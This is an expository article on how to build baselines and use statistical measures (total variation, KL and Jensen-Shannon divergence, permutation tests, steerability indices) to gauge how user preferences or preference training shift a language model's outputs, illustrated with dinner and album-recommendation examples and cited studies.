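# Baselines for measuring how preference data changes a language model's output

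## What a baseline is and why one is needed

A large language model writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities that it computes from the text so far. Preference data is information about what people want from such a model. A user can put it in the prompt by stating a preference, and a developer can use it in training to make the answers that people chose more likely. To measure how much the data changed the model's output in either case, researchers need to compare that output with a baseline, which is the output of the same model without the data.

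Suppose a user writes that they are vegetarian and asks what to cook for dinner, and the model suggests mushroom risotto. The answer suits the user, but risotto is a common suggestion, and the model might have made it to anyone. To find out whether the statement about diet affected the answer, we also need to know what the model suggests without it.

A model can do well on a test of personalization without using the preference it was given. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) paired each of 1,000 preferences with a request that comes later in the conversation. Their scoring rules count no violation when an answer never mentions the preference but happens not to conflict with it, so a model can pass by luck. To make this less likely, they chose requests where an ordinary answer would probably conflict with the preference, such as someone with a severe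 gluten intolerance asking for must-try restaurants in Rome. They also sampled answers from five models that had not seen the preference, and favoured the pairs where those answers most often violated it. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) follows the same principle and rejects a question about which companies have the most generous sick leave, because the question gives the preference away. This selection makes a good answer stronger evidence that the model used the preference. However, because the requests were chosen for conflict, the scores do not show how far a preference changes the answer to an ordinary question about dinner.

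Wording, like chance, can make answers look more personalized than they are. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) gave a model 100 ordinary prompts and told it to write as if it knew the user well, without giving it information about any user. A judge model rated how personalized the answers were on a ten-point scale. The mean rating was 1.90 without the instruction and 8.89 with it. When the judge had a user profile to check the answers against, the instruction still raised the rating, but by less.

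They solve this with a test whose baseline they know in advance. Each simulated user has a writing style, such as enthusiastic, and a random draw decides whether users with that style like or dislike a trait in answers, such as persuasiveness. To calculate an answer's reward, they multiply the user's preference for each trait by the judge's rating of how strongly the answer shows it, then add up the results. Each preference averages zero across draws and is independent of any answer written without the user's history. A model that ignores the user therefore gets an average reward of zero, no matter how biased the judge is. The limitation is that the preferences are arbitrary. Real vegetarians, for example, share tastes that a model may already know about, but the test is deliberately designed not to reward such knowledge.

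### Answers as draws from a distribution

Asking once more without the statement does not settle the dinner case either, because the model may answer the same question differently each time. Each answer is a random draw from the prompt's output distribution, which is the set of probabilities with which the model gives each possible answer. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) calls comparing individual outputs "fundamentally flawed" for this reason. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) frames the problem as a statistical test of whether two prompts have different output distributions, based on repeated answers to each.

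Suppose that many repetitions of the dinner request gave the following frequencies, in per cent (again invented).

| Suggestion | Without the statement | With the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Roast chicken | 40 | 0 |
| Mushroom risotto | 30 | 15 |
| Vegetable pasta | 20 | 10 |
| Lentil stew | 10 | 75 |

The statement affects the output, since chicken no longer appears. Yet a user who gets risotto is getting an answer that the statement made half as likely. If the statement had only removed chicken, the other dishes would have kept their proportions, and risotto would have risen to 50 per cent, pasta to 33 and lentil stew to 17. Instead, lentil stew makes up three quarters of the answers. The model has also shifted towards a dish that people associate with vegetarians and away from others that a vegetarian could eat just as well. The share of vegetarian dishes, which rises from 60 to 100 per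 cent, would not show this shift. Various distance measures reduce such a table to a single number, but each misses some kinds of change.

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much personalization narrows the options in an answer. It divides the range of options in the personalized answer by the range in the generic answer, so a value below 1 indicates narrowing. Some narrowing is desirable for a vegetarian, but the ratio alone cannot distinguish the removal of a chicken dish from the removal of a risotto that the user could eat.

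A baseline can also reveal when a preference makes a model's answers less accurate. In *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked language models factual questions with and without a stated preference, such as a liking for concise answers. Of the questions each model answered correctly without the preference, GPT-4.1 got 5% wrong with it, and Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, got 26% wrong. An evaluation that checked only whether answers followed the preference could have counted these errors as successes. When answers are sampled randomly, though, part of such an error rate may be due to chance. If a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly with or without the preference, then after a correct answer it has a 10% chance of getting the question wrong when asked again. Repeating the initially correct questions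 without the preference would show how many errors to expect from chance alone.

### Preferences in the prompt and preferences in training

In the dinner example the preference acts through the prompt, but it need not be stated outright. In one conversation written by Zhao and colleagues, a user turns down Mexican, Thai and Indian restaurants in favour of mild pasta, and the model has to infer that they cannot eat spicy food. In another, a school librarian mentions a gluten intolerance in passing while planning a reading event. Software may also add a stored profile or a history of earlier chats to the prompt. Many studies instead use a persona, which is a description of a person whom the model is to imitate or answer for, often little more than an age and a level of education. Such a persona is a loose stand-in for preferences, because it describes who someone is and leaves the model to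 guess what they want. In all these cases the model stays the same, and removing the text removes its effect.

Preference data for training is usually recorded as triplets of a prompt, the answer someone chose and the answer they rejected, which *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) writes as (x, y⁺, y⁻). If annotators keep choosing lentil stew over roast chicken, a model trained on their choices will tend to suggest stew more readily to everyone. The triplet does not include the reason for the choice, and an annotator may have chosen the stew only because that answer included a recipe. Spohn and colleagues point out that widely used collections such as UltraFeedback, Anthropic HH and HelpSteer3 also do not link annotations to individual users. After training, the influence of the triplets is in the model's parameters,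 the numbers that determine its probabilities. Deleting text from the prompt cannot remove that influence, so the baseline has to be another model.

The choice of baseline model depends on the stages of training. Developers start from a base model, which has learned to predict text from very large collections of documents. Given a question, a base model may continue with an answer or with more questions of the same kind, since documents contain both. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on example answers so that it responds like an assistant. Preference optimization usually follows. It makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones, and it commonly includes a penalty for moving far from a fixed model, called the reference model. Developers vary this sequence and repeat parts of it. The example answers in SFT also already reflect someone's idea of a good answer, so it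 is not obvious which stage first introduces preferences.

Comparing models across the stages is also difficult because base models cannot follow instructions. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) therefore replaces questions about favourite animals with unfinished sentences, such as "My clear preference among animals is the", and measures the probability of each animal as the next word. An assistant would normally be asked a question, but if the two models receive different wording, a difference in their output could come from the prompt as well as the model.

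The model that training starts from matters just as much. Okite and colleagues compared Mistral-7B with Janus-7B, which they describe as a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on preferences, and found that Janus failed to respect users' stated preferences more often, by 8%. They conclude that naive fine-tuning on preference data does not make a model robust. But the Mistral model they list is the Instruct version, which is itself a tuned assistant. The difference isolates the effect of the preference data only if Janus started from that same version and the training changed nothing else.

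### One effect, several counterfactuals

A baseline is the counterfactual output that the model would have produced without the preference data, with everything else the same. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) uses one framework for two kinds of comparison, where S(x) is the output distribution of a system S on an input x. The first changes the input and compares S(x) with S(x′), which suits preference data placed in the prompt. The second keeps the input but changes the system, comparing S(x) with S′(x), which suits preference data used in training. A doctor cannot both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated, but an experimenter can run the same model with and without the data in its prompt, thousands of times and at little cost. If the data was used in training, the comparison requires a second training run, and researchers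 often settle for whatever earlier version of the model is available.

Keeping everything else the same means, first, using the same model. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine openly available models to state probabilities for a traveller's choice among 300 airports. They averaged the results over up to 20 calls and checked the patterns on restaurants and products. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distributions of differently sized Llama models were 0.36 to 0.50 apart. Changes to the prompt, including the traveller's age and education (demographic details, not stated preferences), shifted a model's distribution by 0.13 to 0.33. The probabilities a model states may not match how often it would pick each airport. Still, someone who compared one model's answers to vegetarians with another model's answers to everybody could easily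 mistake a difference between models for an effect of diet.

Even with the model fixed, the baseline depends on what is removed from the prompt. Deleting the vegetarian's sentence shows what that sentence changed, given whatever else stays in the prompt. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025) describes a method that uses language models to select items such as flights or headphones for a user, and includes a test that removes the user's own statement but keeps a persona. Over 40 runs per setting, the statement helped Llama on all four datasets with one of the two selection procedures and generally with the other. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, runs with and without the statement were mostly hard to tell apart. Gemini may have made poor use of the statement, or the persona may already have contained some of the same information. In the second case, the statement would have made more difference if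 the persona had been left out of the baseline.

Measuring how one user differs from others requires the answers that other users get. Any profile may make a model terser or more cautious, and a comparison with no profile would count that change as an effect of the user's preferences. The two baselines can give quite different results, as an experiment on evaluators in *UXBench Pro* (2026) illustrates. An evaluator preferred the answer written without the user's profile in 62.5% of comparisons when it could not see the profile and in 54.8% when it could, a shift of 7.7 percentage points. Replacing the true profile with a scrambled one removed 57% of that shift, so the true profile moved the judgments by only about 4.4 points relative to the scrambled one. The experiment measured judgments of answers rather than the answers themselves, but the same arithmetic applies to a model that writes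 dinner suggestions.

Comparing a model's responses to the same prompts before and after training on a dataset shows what the training changed. Those changes can affect other comparisons, such as the one between prompts that state a preference and prompts that don't. Suppose that preference training raises the share of vegetarian suggestions from 60 to 90 per cent for users who say nothing about their diet, while vegetarians get 100 per cent before and after. The measured effect of saying "I'm vegetarian" shrinks from 40 points to 10 because the baseline has risen, though the model serves vegetarians as well as before. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) account for this when they measure steerability, or how far prompts can move a model from its baseline in a chosen direction. They first measure how the model behaves without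 steering, then consider how much room that leaves for movement in each direction.

### Without preference information is not without values

A model that has no information about a user's preferences can still be more likely to produce some outputs than others. In the invented table, the model suggests chicken four times in ten to a user who has mentioned no diet. This tendency comes from the recipes in its training documents, the example answers, and the annotators' choices. Deleting the user's sentence removes none of these influences. Going back to a base model removes the influence of the annotators but not that of the recipes.

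In a small example, Miehling and colleagues asked six unsteered models whether they would say various statements expressing personality traits and attitudes. The answers were often far from the midpoint of the scale, and on openness one model, Phi-3-mini, was almost at the end of it. Yet when they asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, another of the six, whether it often starts arguments, its unsteered reply included the claim that it was "designed to be neutral and objective". We need evidence other than a model's description of itself to determine whose opinions its default answers resemble.

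Sometimes a baseline predicts well because the model's existing assumptions about people are accurate. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 predict individual people's yes-or-no answers, with and without information about what each person wanted. They observe that this information helps only where people differ, since otherwise the model can rely on its assumptions about everyone. People did differ in their tasks, where the answers to a question had an average entropy of 0.77 bits (1 bit would mean an even split). Even so, in a task about which email addresses a form should accept, predictions were slightly worse with paragraphs users wrote about their own preferences than with no information. The difference may be noise, but the paragraphs may also have been inaccurate. One user wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk,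 then later accepted one that ended in .edu.

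## Turning two sets of answers into a measured shift

Researchers who compare two output distributions can rarely see either one directly, because companies usually show outsiders a commercial model's answers but not the full set of probabilities behind them. Outsiders therefore estimate each distribution by collecting many answers and counting them. They then need a way to measure the difference and to tell a real difference from one due to chance.

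### From repeated answers to a distribution

Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, describe a procedure that uses only the model's answers. They choose a task and a model, then fix the wording of the prompt and settings such as the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words. They send the prompt N times, each time in a fresh session, because the model might repeat or avoid its earlier answers if they were in its context. They estimate the probability of a particular dish or album as the share of the N answers that name it. They then add the preference and repeat the procedure to get the second distribution.

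The settings include how the preference reaches the model. In their main experiments, Garcia-Lorite and Merino sent information about the user in one message and the question in the next, and the album the user disliked still appeared occasionally in the answers. When they put both in a single message, or put the information in an uploaded file, the stated dislike had a stronger effect and the album never appeared.

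Before counting answers, researchers have to decide which ones to treat as the same. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked for an album recommendation in 20 words, 50 runs at the lowest temperature produced 23 different texts, all recommending the same album. Under other conditions, they got 50 different texts but only five albums. If researchers counted texts, two samples from one prompt could appear to have almost nothing in common.

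Grouping answers can also introduce errors. In a second experiment by the same authors, a model classified a borrower's risk and explained why. Some answers began with "High risk" and corrected themselves to "Medium risk" a few lines later. Counting the first classification gave a substantial error rate, while counting the final one gave an error rate of zero. A dinner suggestion that opens with chicken and ends with a vegetarian alternative would raise the same problem. The same rule has to apply to both samples, and the person sorting the answers should preferably not know which prompt produced them.

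### Three distances

Call the baseline distribution P and the distribution with the preference Q, so that P(a) and Q(a) are the probabilities of an answer a. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

In the table of invented dinner answers, the vegetarian's statement changed the shares of the four dishes by 40, 15, 10 and 65 percentage points. Half the total is 65 points, so the distance between the two columns is 0.65. This is the share of probability that must move between dishes to turn one column into the other. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

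KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(a) log₂ (Q(a) / P(a))

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. For the dinner table, the divergence from the distribution with the statement to the one without is 1.93 bits. In the other order it is infinite, because roast chicken has a probability of 40 per cent in one column and zero in the other. KL(Q ‖ P) is infinite whenever Q gives any probability to an answer to which P gives zero probability. This is awkward with samples, because an album that appears once in 50 answers with a preference and never in 50 without it makes the divergence infinite, even though the model might eventually have named it in either case. Adding a small amount to every count avoids the infinity, but the result then depends on the amount.

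The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids it by comparing both distributions with their midpoint, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

Every answer that occurs in either distribution has some probability in M, so the result is always finite. It is also the same whichever distribution comes first, and in bits it lies between 0 and 1. For the dinner table it is 0.43. The three formulas work for any reference distribution, including an average baseline, which is the mean of the distributions obtained under many users' preferences. None of them accounts for what the answers mean, so lentil stew counts as just as different from vegetable pasta as from roast chicken.

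### The album experiment

Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked gemini-3.1-flash-lite, a small Google model, for the best music album ever, and told it to name one band and album without explanation. They ran each condition 50 times at each of three temperatures. At the lowest temperature, 0.8, the baseline answers named two albums: Pink Floyd's *The Dark Side of the Moon*, with a share of 0.90, and the Beatles' *Abbey Road*, with 0.10. The table shows how information about the user changed those shares. Garcia-Lorite and Merino give the two largest shares in each condition, and the others can be calculated from the distances they report.

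| What the model learns about the user | *Dark Side* | *Abbey Road* | Other albums | TV | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | – | – |
| Thinks *Dark Side* is overrated | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Doesn't like Pink Floyd | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Doesn't like *Dark Side* | 0 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Taste for The Kinks | 0 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
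| Taste for Miles Davis | 0.02 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Taste for Eminem, or for T. Rex | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Is Nigerian (demographic, not a preference) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Saying that the user doesn't like Pink Floyd cut recommendations of a Pink Floyd album from 45 answers in 50 at baseline to nine in 50. The statement had a large effect but still fell short, since someone who doesn't like the band presumably doesn't want one of its albums. Without the baseline, the nine answers would look like a failure to use the preference. When the statement named the album, no answers recommended it at this temperature, but 4% did at the two higher temperatures.

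The distance can be large even when the model has not found something to suit the user. The direct dislike has a distance of 0.90, but most of the shift went to *Abbey Road*, which was already the second choice for everybody. When the user had a taste for Paul McCartney, nearly all the answers were also *Abbey Road*, and none were his solo albums. Tastes for the Kinks and Miles Davis did lead to albums by those artists, *The Kinks Are the Village Green Preservation Society* and *Kind of Blue*.

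Other tastes reinforced the default. With a taste for Eminem or T. Rex in the prompt, the model recommended *The Dark Side of the Moon* in all 50 runs, so its recommendations varied less than when the user stated no taste. Calling an artist underrated could undo the effect of a taste. A taste for Bach made Glenn Gould's 1955 recording of the *Goldberg Variations* the leading answer, with 70%, but when the prompt called Bach underrated, Pink Floyd led again, with 90%.

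Total variation distance and Jensen-Shannon divergence mostly rank the conditions alike, but Jensen-Shannon divergence gives more weight to answers that appear in only one of the two sets. Calling the album overrated and mentioning that the user is Nigerian have similar total variation distances, 0.16 and 0.20, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence is almost five times as large for mentioning nationality. Calling the album overrated only shifted answers between two albums already in the baseline, while mentioning nationality brought in albums that the baseline sample lacked, including one by Fela Kuti, and *Abbey Road* dropped out. Total variation is easier to interpret for a researcher who wants to know how many answers changed.

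### Answer format moves the baseline

Garcia-Lorite and Merino also asked for the best album without restricting the answer, and got 50 ranked lists of four to seven albums at each temperature. The Beatles' *Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band* led the overall ranking. *The Dark Side of the Moon*, which the model chose nine times in ten when it could name only one album, generally came third or fourth. At temperature 0.8, neither album from the single-answer baseline came first in any list. The total variation distance between the two formats' top choices is therefore 1, which is larger than the shift caused by either dislike.

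If someone had used the lists as the baseline and then asked for a single album on behalf of an Eminem fan, they would have concluded that liking Eminem changed every answer, when it actually changed five in 50.

Forced choices can also make a baseline look more decided than it is. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depends, instead of choosing. When asked directly which value they preferred, the models took one of these options in 48.2% to 100% of cases. A similar problem arises with numerical answers. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) simulated answers to a survey about retirement using personas, some built from demographic details alone. The answers from its main model, Qwen3-14B, were spread smoothly when it could choose any number from 0 to 100, but clustered around a few values when it had to choose a multiple of ten. Both versions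 underestimated the average.

Nobody has found a rule for converting results from one format to another. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found notable differences between models' ratings on a five-point scale and their open answers to the same questions. According to the literature review in *GYROval* (2026), researchers disagree even about the direction of the effect. One team found that multiple-choice answers are almost random once corrected for the order and labels of the options. Another found that cultural differences grow when models can answer freely, and a third found little difference between formats.

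Distances also change with the answer format. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that rating scales give lower divergences than multiple choice partly for mechanical reasons, because ratings don't force the options to compete. The safest comparison therefore uses the same format with and without the preference. If a study uses several formats, each needs its own baseline.

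### How much distance chance produces

Two samples of 50 answers to the same prompt will usually differ a little. When a model gives an answer with probability p, the standard error of that answer's share of a sample of N is √(p(1−p)/N), which is 0.042 for p = 0.9 and N = 50. The difference between two such samples has a standard error √2 times as large, or 0.06.

Garcia-Lorite and Merino use this figure, or three answers in 50, as their tolerance. They classify the leading album as reinforced or weakened only if its share changes by more than 0.06. They intend this for description, but one standard error is a low bar. Even if the information about the user had no effect, about one comparison in four would exceed it. Chance may therefore explain why telling the model that the user was Spanish (again a demographic detail) "weakened" the leading album at temperature 0.8, from 0.90 to 0.80,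 but left its share unchanged at temperature 1.3. The drop of 0.72 for the stated dislike of Pink Floyd is about ten standard errors, too large to be explained by chance.

All comparisons at a given temperature use the same 50 baseline answers. If Pink Floyd came up unusually often in that sample, every other condition would seem to make the band less common. Extra runs are therefore most useful in the baseline, where they make every comparison more precise.

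To show how the error depends on the number of runs, Garcia-Lorite and Merino collected 300 answers at temperature 2.0 for both the baseline and the direct dislike. For each sample size, they then drew 1,000 bootstrap samples at random from the 300 answers, allowing repeats, and measured how far each sample was from the full set. Larger samples were closer to the full set and varied less. At any given size, the dislike condition was noisier because its answers were spread over more albums. Increasing the runs from 50 to 300 raised the number of albums in that condition from 7 to 11, while the baseline still had two. The bootstrap can only redraw albums that appeared in the 300 runs, so it can't account for rarer ones.

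#### Why small samples exaggerate distances

Chance errors in a single share average out to zero, but total variation distance ignores their sign, so two samples from identical distributions have an average distance above zero. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026), which compares simulated survey answers with those of real people, estimates this excess from the standard errors. If an error follows a normal distribution, its average absolute value is about 0.8 times the standard error. For the album baseline, this gives an expected distance of about 0.05 between two samples of 50. With ten equally likely albums, it would be 0.24. A shift of 0.20 could therefore be solid evidence of a real change if a question has two likely answers, but only noise if it has ten.

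The Jensen-Shannon divergence has a similar bias. It equals the entropy of the midpoint minus the average entropy of the two distributions, where entropy measures how widely the answers are spread. Small samples miss some of that spread. With r possible answers and n runs, the estimated entropy is too low by about (r−1)/2n in natural-log units, a standard approximation given in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026). If the two distributions are identical, the midpoint's entropy is too low by only half as much, because it is estimated from twice as many runs. The estimated divergence is then about (r−1)/4n when it should be zero. With ten possible answers and 50 runs per prompt, that is about 0.065 bits, more than the Jensen-Shannon divergence for the Eminem fan. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) derives a corresponding bias for word frequencies, which depends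 on the number of distinct words relative to the length of the texts.

Sampling the baseline twice and comparing the two sets of answers directly measures how much they differ by chance. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) did this with models from five families in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. In one task, the models chose which of two groups of people to save from death. The other two tasks used BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, and DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday moral conflicts. The researchers added short texts in favour of one option, including a user's stated preference, an emotional appeal and a survey result. These shifted choices by an average of 15.0 percentage points in the first task, 17.7 in BBQ and 12.3 in DailyDilemmas. When the researchers repeated the baseline without any added text, choices shifted by 1.1,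 1.7 and 2.5 points, respectively.

*DefaultShift* (2026) subtracts this self-distance from its results for models that generate images, using pairs of bootstrap samples from the reference model. It keeps any negative values, since setting them to zero would bring back the upward bias. It cautions that the corrected score is still not free of bias, because the noise between two samples of one model may differ from the noise between two models. In the album experiment, subtraction would make the largest shifts too small. When an album really drops from 0.90 to zero, errors in the baseline go in both directions and cancel out, so there is no excess to subtract.

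#### Testing whether anything changed

A permutation test measures how often chance alone would produce a distance at least as large as the one observed. The 50 baseline answers and the 50 for the Eminem fan together contain 95 votes for *The Dark Side of the Moon* and five for *Abbey Road*, all five from the baseline. If liking Eminem makes no difference, those five ended up in the same half by luck. Shuffling the 100 answers and dividing them in two again gives a distance of 0.10 only when all five land in the same half, which happens in about 5.6% of shuffles. This narrowly misses the usual 5% standard for showing an effect. At temperature 2.0, however, the baseline contained nine votes for *Abbey Road* and the Eminem condition again had none, and a distance that large occurs in 0.3% of shuffles.

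The shift is therefore probably real, but the mention of Eminem may have little to do with it. Garcia-Lorite and Merino got the same unanimous result at all three temperatures when the only added text was "I love music." To separate the effect of a preference's content from the effect of adding any text, a researcher needs placebo text that should not affect the answer.

The same shuffling works for long answers that are tedious to sort by hand. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They calculate how similar the baseline answers are to each other and to the answers from the changed prompt. They measure the effect as the Jensen-Shannon divergence between these two sets of similarities. They then pool all the answers, repeatedly divide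 them at random and recalculate the divergence each time, which requires no further calls to the model. If c of B random divisions give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is (1 + c)/(1 + B).

They tried the test on a healthcare question, with and without an instruction to adopt a role. The roles are personas, not preferences, but the results illustrate why a distance needs a significance test. For GPT-4, the effect was 0.22 with the role of a doctor and 0.32 with that of a comedian, and only the second was statistically significant. For Gemma-2-9B, a smaller model, an effect of 0.24 with the role of a nurse was significant. Only the comparison with shuffled answers shows that GPT-4's 0.22 could easily be chance and Gemma-2-9B's 0.24 probably wasn't.

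A non-significant result means only that the test found no difference in these similarity scores with this many answers. The two distributions may still differ. The embedding may miss a change that matters to the user, and Rauba and his co-authors found effects harder to detect in longer prompts. Testing many preferences carries the opposite risk of false positives. Out of 20 preferences with no effect, one will on average pass the 5% threshold by chance. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, but then each test needs more answers to detect an effect of the same size.

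### Room to move

A shift can only be as large as the baseline allows. A user whose taste made *The Dark Side of the Moon* more likely could raise its share by 0.10 at most, while a user who disliked it could lower it by 0.90. The steerability index of Miehling and colleagues was an early attempt to take this into account. To steer a model, they added principles to the prompt, each expressing one side of a trait such as agreeableness, then asked the same kind of yes-or-no questions as at baseline. These descriptions of a personality are again a stand-in for preferences. For steering in the positive direction, the index is

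γ⁺ = [W(p, p̂⁺) − W(p⁺, p̂⁺)] / W(p̂⁺, p̂⁻)

where p describes the model's behaviour at baseline and p⁺ its behaviour after steering. The profiles p̂⁺ and p̂⁻ are the extremes, in which every answer goes in the positive or the negative direction. W is the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the probability that has to move by how far it has to go. The numerator is thus the distance to the positive extreme before steering minus the distance that remains afterwards. The negative index γ⁻ does the same for the other end.

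If a single number between 0 and 1 describes the behaviour, the index is the change in that number. From a baseline of 0.8, steering up to 0.95 scores 0.15, and steering down to 0.4 scores 0.40. The upward shift scores much lower even though it covers 75% of the 0.2 available above the baseline, while the downward shift covers 50% of the 0.8 available below it.

Miehling and colleagues describe the index as relative to the room available, but the formula divides by the length of the whole scale. From a baseline of 0.8, the highest possible positive score is therefore 0.2. With one principle in the prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored an average of 0.22 in the positive direction and 0.56 in the negative. The model may be harder to steer in the positive direction, or its baselines may have been too high to allow much positive change. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) suggests the second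 explanation for one trait, openness, which was already close to the maximum without steering.

The problem also appears in newer data on stated preferences. In the life-saving task of Blandfort and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.2 chose young people over old people 77.2% of the time at baseline. This rose to 96.9% when the user preferred to save the young and fell to 44.6% when the user preferred to save the old. The shift toward the old was larger in percentage points (32.6 against 19.7), but the shift toward the young was larger as a share of the maximum possible shift in each direction (86% against 42%).

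The share of room closed becomes unreliable near the ends of the scale. The Eminem fan, for example, closed 100% of the room based on five answers. Blandfort and colleagues instead measure the change in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two choices. In the simplified example, log-odds change by 1.56 in the move from 0.8 to 0.95 and by 1.79 in the move from 0.8 to 0.4, so the two moves are nearly equal. Log-odds become infinite at 0 and 1, so the researchers add half an answer to each count. Since each scale favours a different comparison, a study should report the baseline and the steered value, from which readers can calculate all three.

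Room to move does not by itself explain why models shift more easily in one direction than the other. A model that chooses both options equally often has the same room on each side, yet Blandfort and colleagues found a significant difference between the two directions in about 40% of such cases in the life-saving task and BBQ. After correction for the number of tests, the proportion was 43.0% in the life-saving task and 28.6% in BBQ. Across all three tasks, the strength of the baseline preference accounted for only about 16% of the variation in this asymmetry.

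Sometimes a preference has the opposite of its intended effect. GPT-5.2 chose the young 57.2% of the time at baseline and 69.9% of the time after the user expressed a preference for saving the old. The researchers reworded the sentence in ten ways, and each time the model chose the young more often than at baseline. The total variation distance here is 0.13, the same as if the model had moved 13 points towards the user's wishes. Measuring whether a preference worked therefore requires the direction of the shift as well as its size.

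Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, set a target and measured how close the model got to it. They asked models to rewrite texts, for instance to be slightly more formal or much harder to read, and scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Their baseline was the user's original text, not what the model would have written without the request. They divided the error in the requested direction by the size of the requested change, so a small request counted as much as a large one. They also measured what share of the total change went in directions the user had not asked for.

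This share was large. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest share in its family, with a median of 0.718. When the researchers asked it to make a text harder to read and said nothing about formality, it tended to make the text more formal too. Comparing only reading difficulty before and after would have missed that change.

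## Removing the preferences from the prompt

Every distance in the album experiment depends on the prompt that produced the baseline answers. When the preference data is in the prompt, the baseline comes from a no-preference prompt, which is the same request with that data removed or replaced by an empty value. There are several ways to write this prompt, and each changes something besides the preference.

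Suppose a cooking app keeps a short profile of each user and puts it before the user's questions. One user's profile has the line "Dietary preference: vegetarian", and the user asks what to cook for dinner. The table lists ways to remove the preference and what else each one might change.

| No-preference prompt | What else might change |
|---|---|
| Delete the line | The prompt is shorter and no longer mentions diet at all |
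| "Dietary preference:" with nothing after it | The format stays the same, but the gap may look like an error or like something the user withheld |
| "Dietary preference: N/A" | Length and format hardly change, but the model may take "N/A" to mean that the user eats everything |
| "I have no dietary preference" | The model learns that any dish will do, which is itself information about what the user wants |
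| "Answer for an average person" | The model has to guess what people in general would say |
| Drop the whole system prompt (the developer's instructions, which come before the user's message) | Instructions about role, tone and format disappear too |

### Deleting or replacing the preference

Deleting the preferences leaves the fewest traces of them in the prompt. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) asked 23 models to rate texts on a five-point scale from the perspective of a demographic group. (The group stands in for preferences, as in most of the studies in this section.) The baseline prompt left out the line describing the group. The study read the probabilities of the five ratings directly from the model, which avoids sampling noise, so any difference between the two results came from the prompt. But the line both specified which group to imitate and changed the task from giving a rating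 to guessing someone else's, so the comparison measures the two effects together.

Deleting a preference can also remove its topic, which may affect the output on its own. For example, the word "dietary" might make salads more likely whatever the user eats. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) describes a way to keep the topic fixed by building conversations from a template with slots for hints about the user's country. A user might mention buying a thermometer at Fnac.com, which suggests France, or write "I am from" and a country's name. The baseline conversation has no such hint but is about the same subject, often temperatures, distances or prices. The model usually has to pick a unit to answer, so even the baseline answers suit some countries better than others.

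Saying that the user has no preference is a risky baseline because it gives the model information. When a user says nothing about diet, the model may allow for the chance that they are vegetarian by suggesting dishes that suit most people. Saying that they have no dietary preference rules out that chance. If the model then suggests roast chicken 55 per cent of the time instead of 40, a vegetarian preference that reduces chicken suggestions to zero will appear to lower the rate by 55 percentage points instead of 40.

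Researchers can also instruct the model to give its default answers. The baseline prompt in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) includes the sentence "Answer using your default judgment without adopting a culture or persona." This discourages imitation, but the prompt also tells the model that it is taking part in an evaluation of cultural values, so it may answer differently than in an ordinary chat. The researchers sampled the baseline at a temperature of 1.0, with up to 20 answers per questionnaire item, but when the model imitated individual respondents, they took one answer per profile at a temperature of 0.2. Any difference in how much the answers vary could therefore come partly from the temperature.

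Some researchers who simulate surveys ask the model to answer as a generic person instead. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) prompted older GPT models to answer as a typical human being, using ten wordings of the prompt, and then added a country of birth and residence to see how much the answers changed. The two prompts are well matched because both ask the model to imitate someone. However, a typical person's answer is not the average of people's answers. If half of all users want chicken and half want stew, the average baseline is an even split, but a model that answers as the typical person may say chicken every time.

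*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) uses prompts with increasing amounts of information. The simplest has the model answer as a human respondent, another names a country, and the fullest also describe a persona. To measure the persona's effect, one should compare the fullest prompts with the country-only prompt, because a comparison with the simplest prompt would also include the effect of the country.

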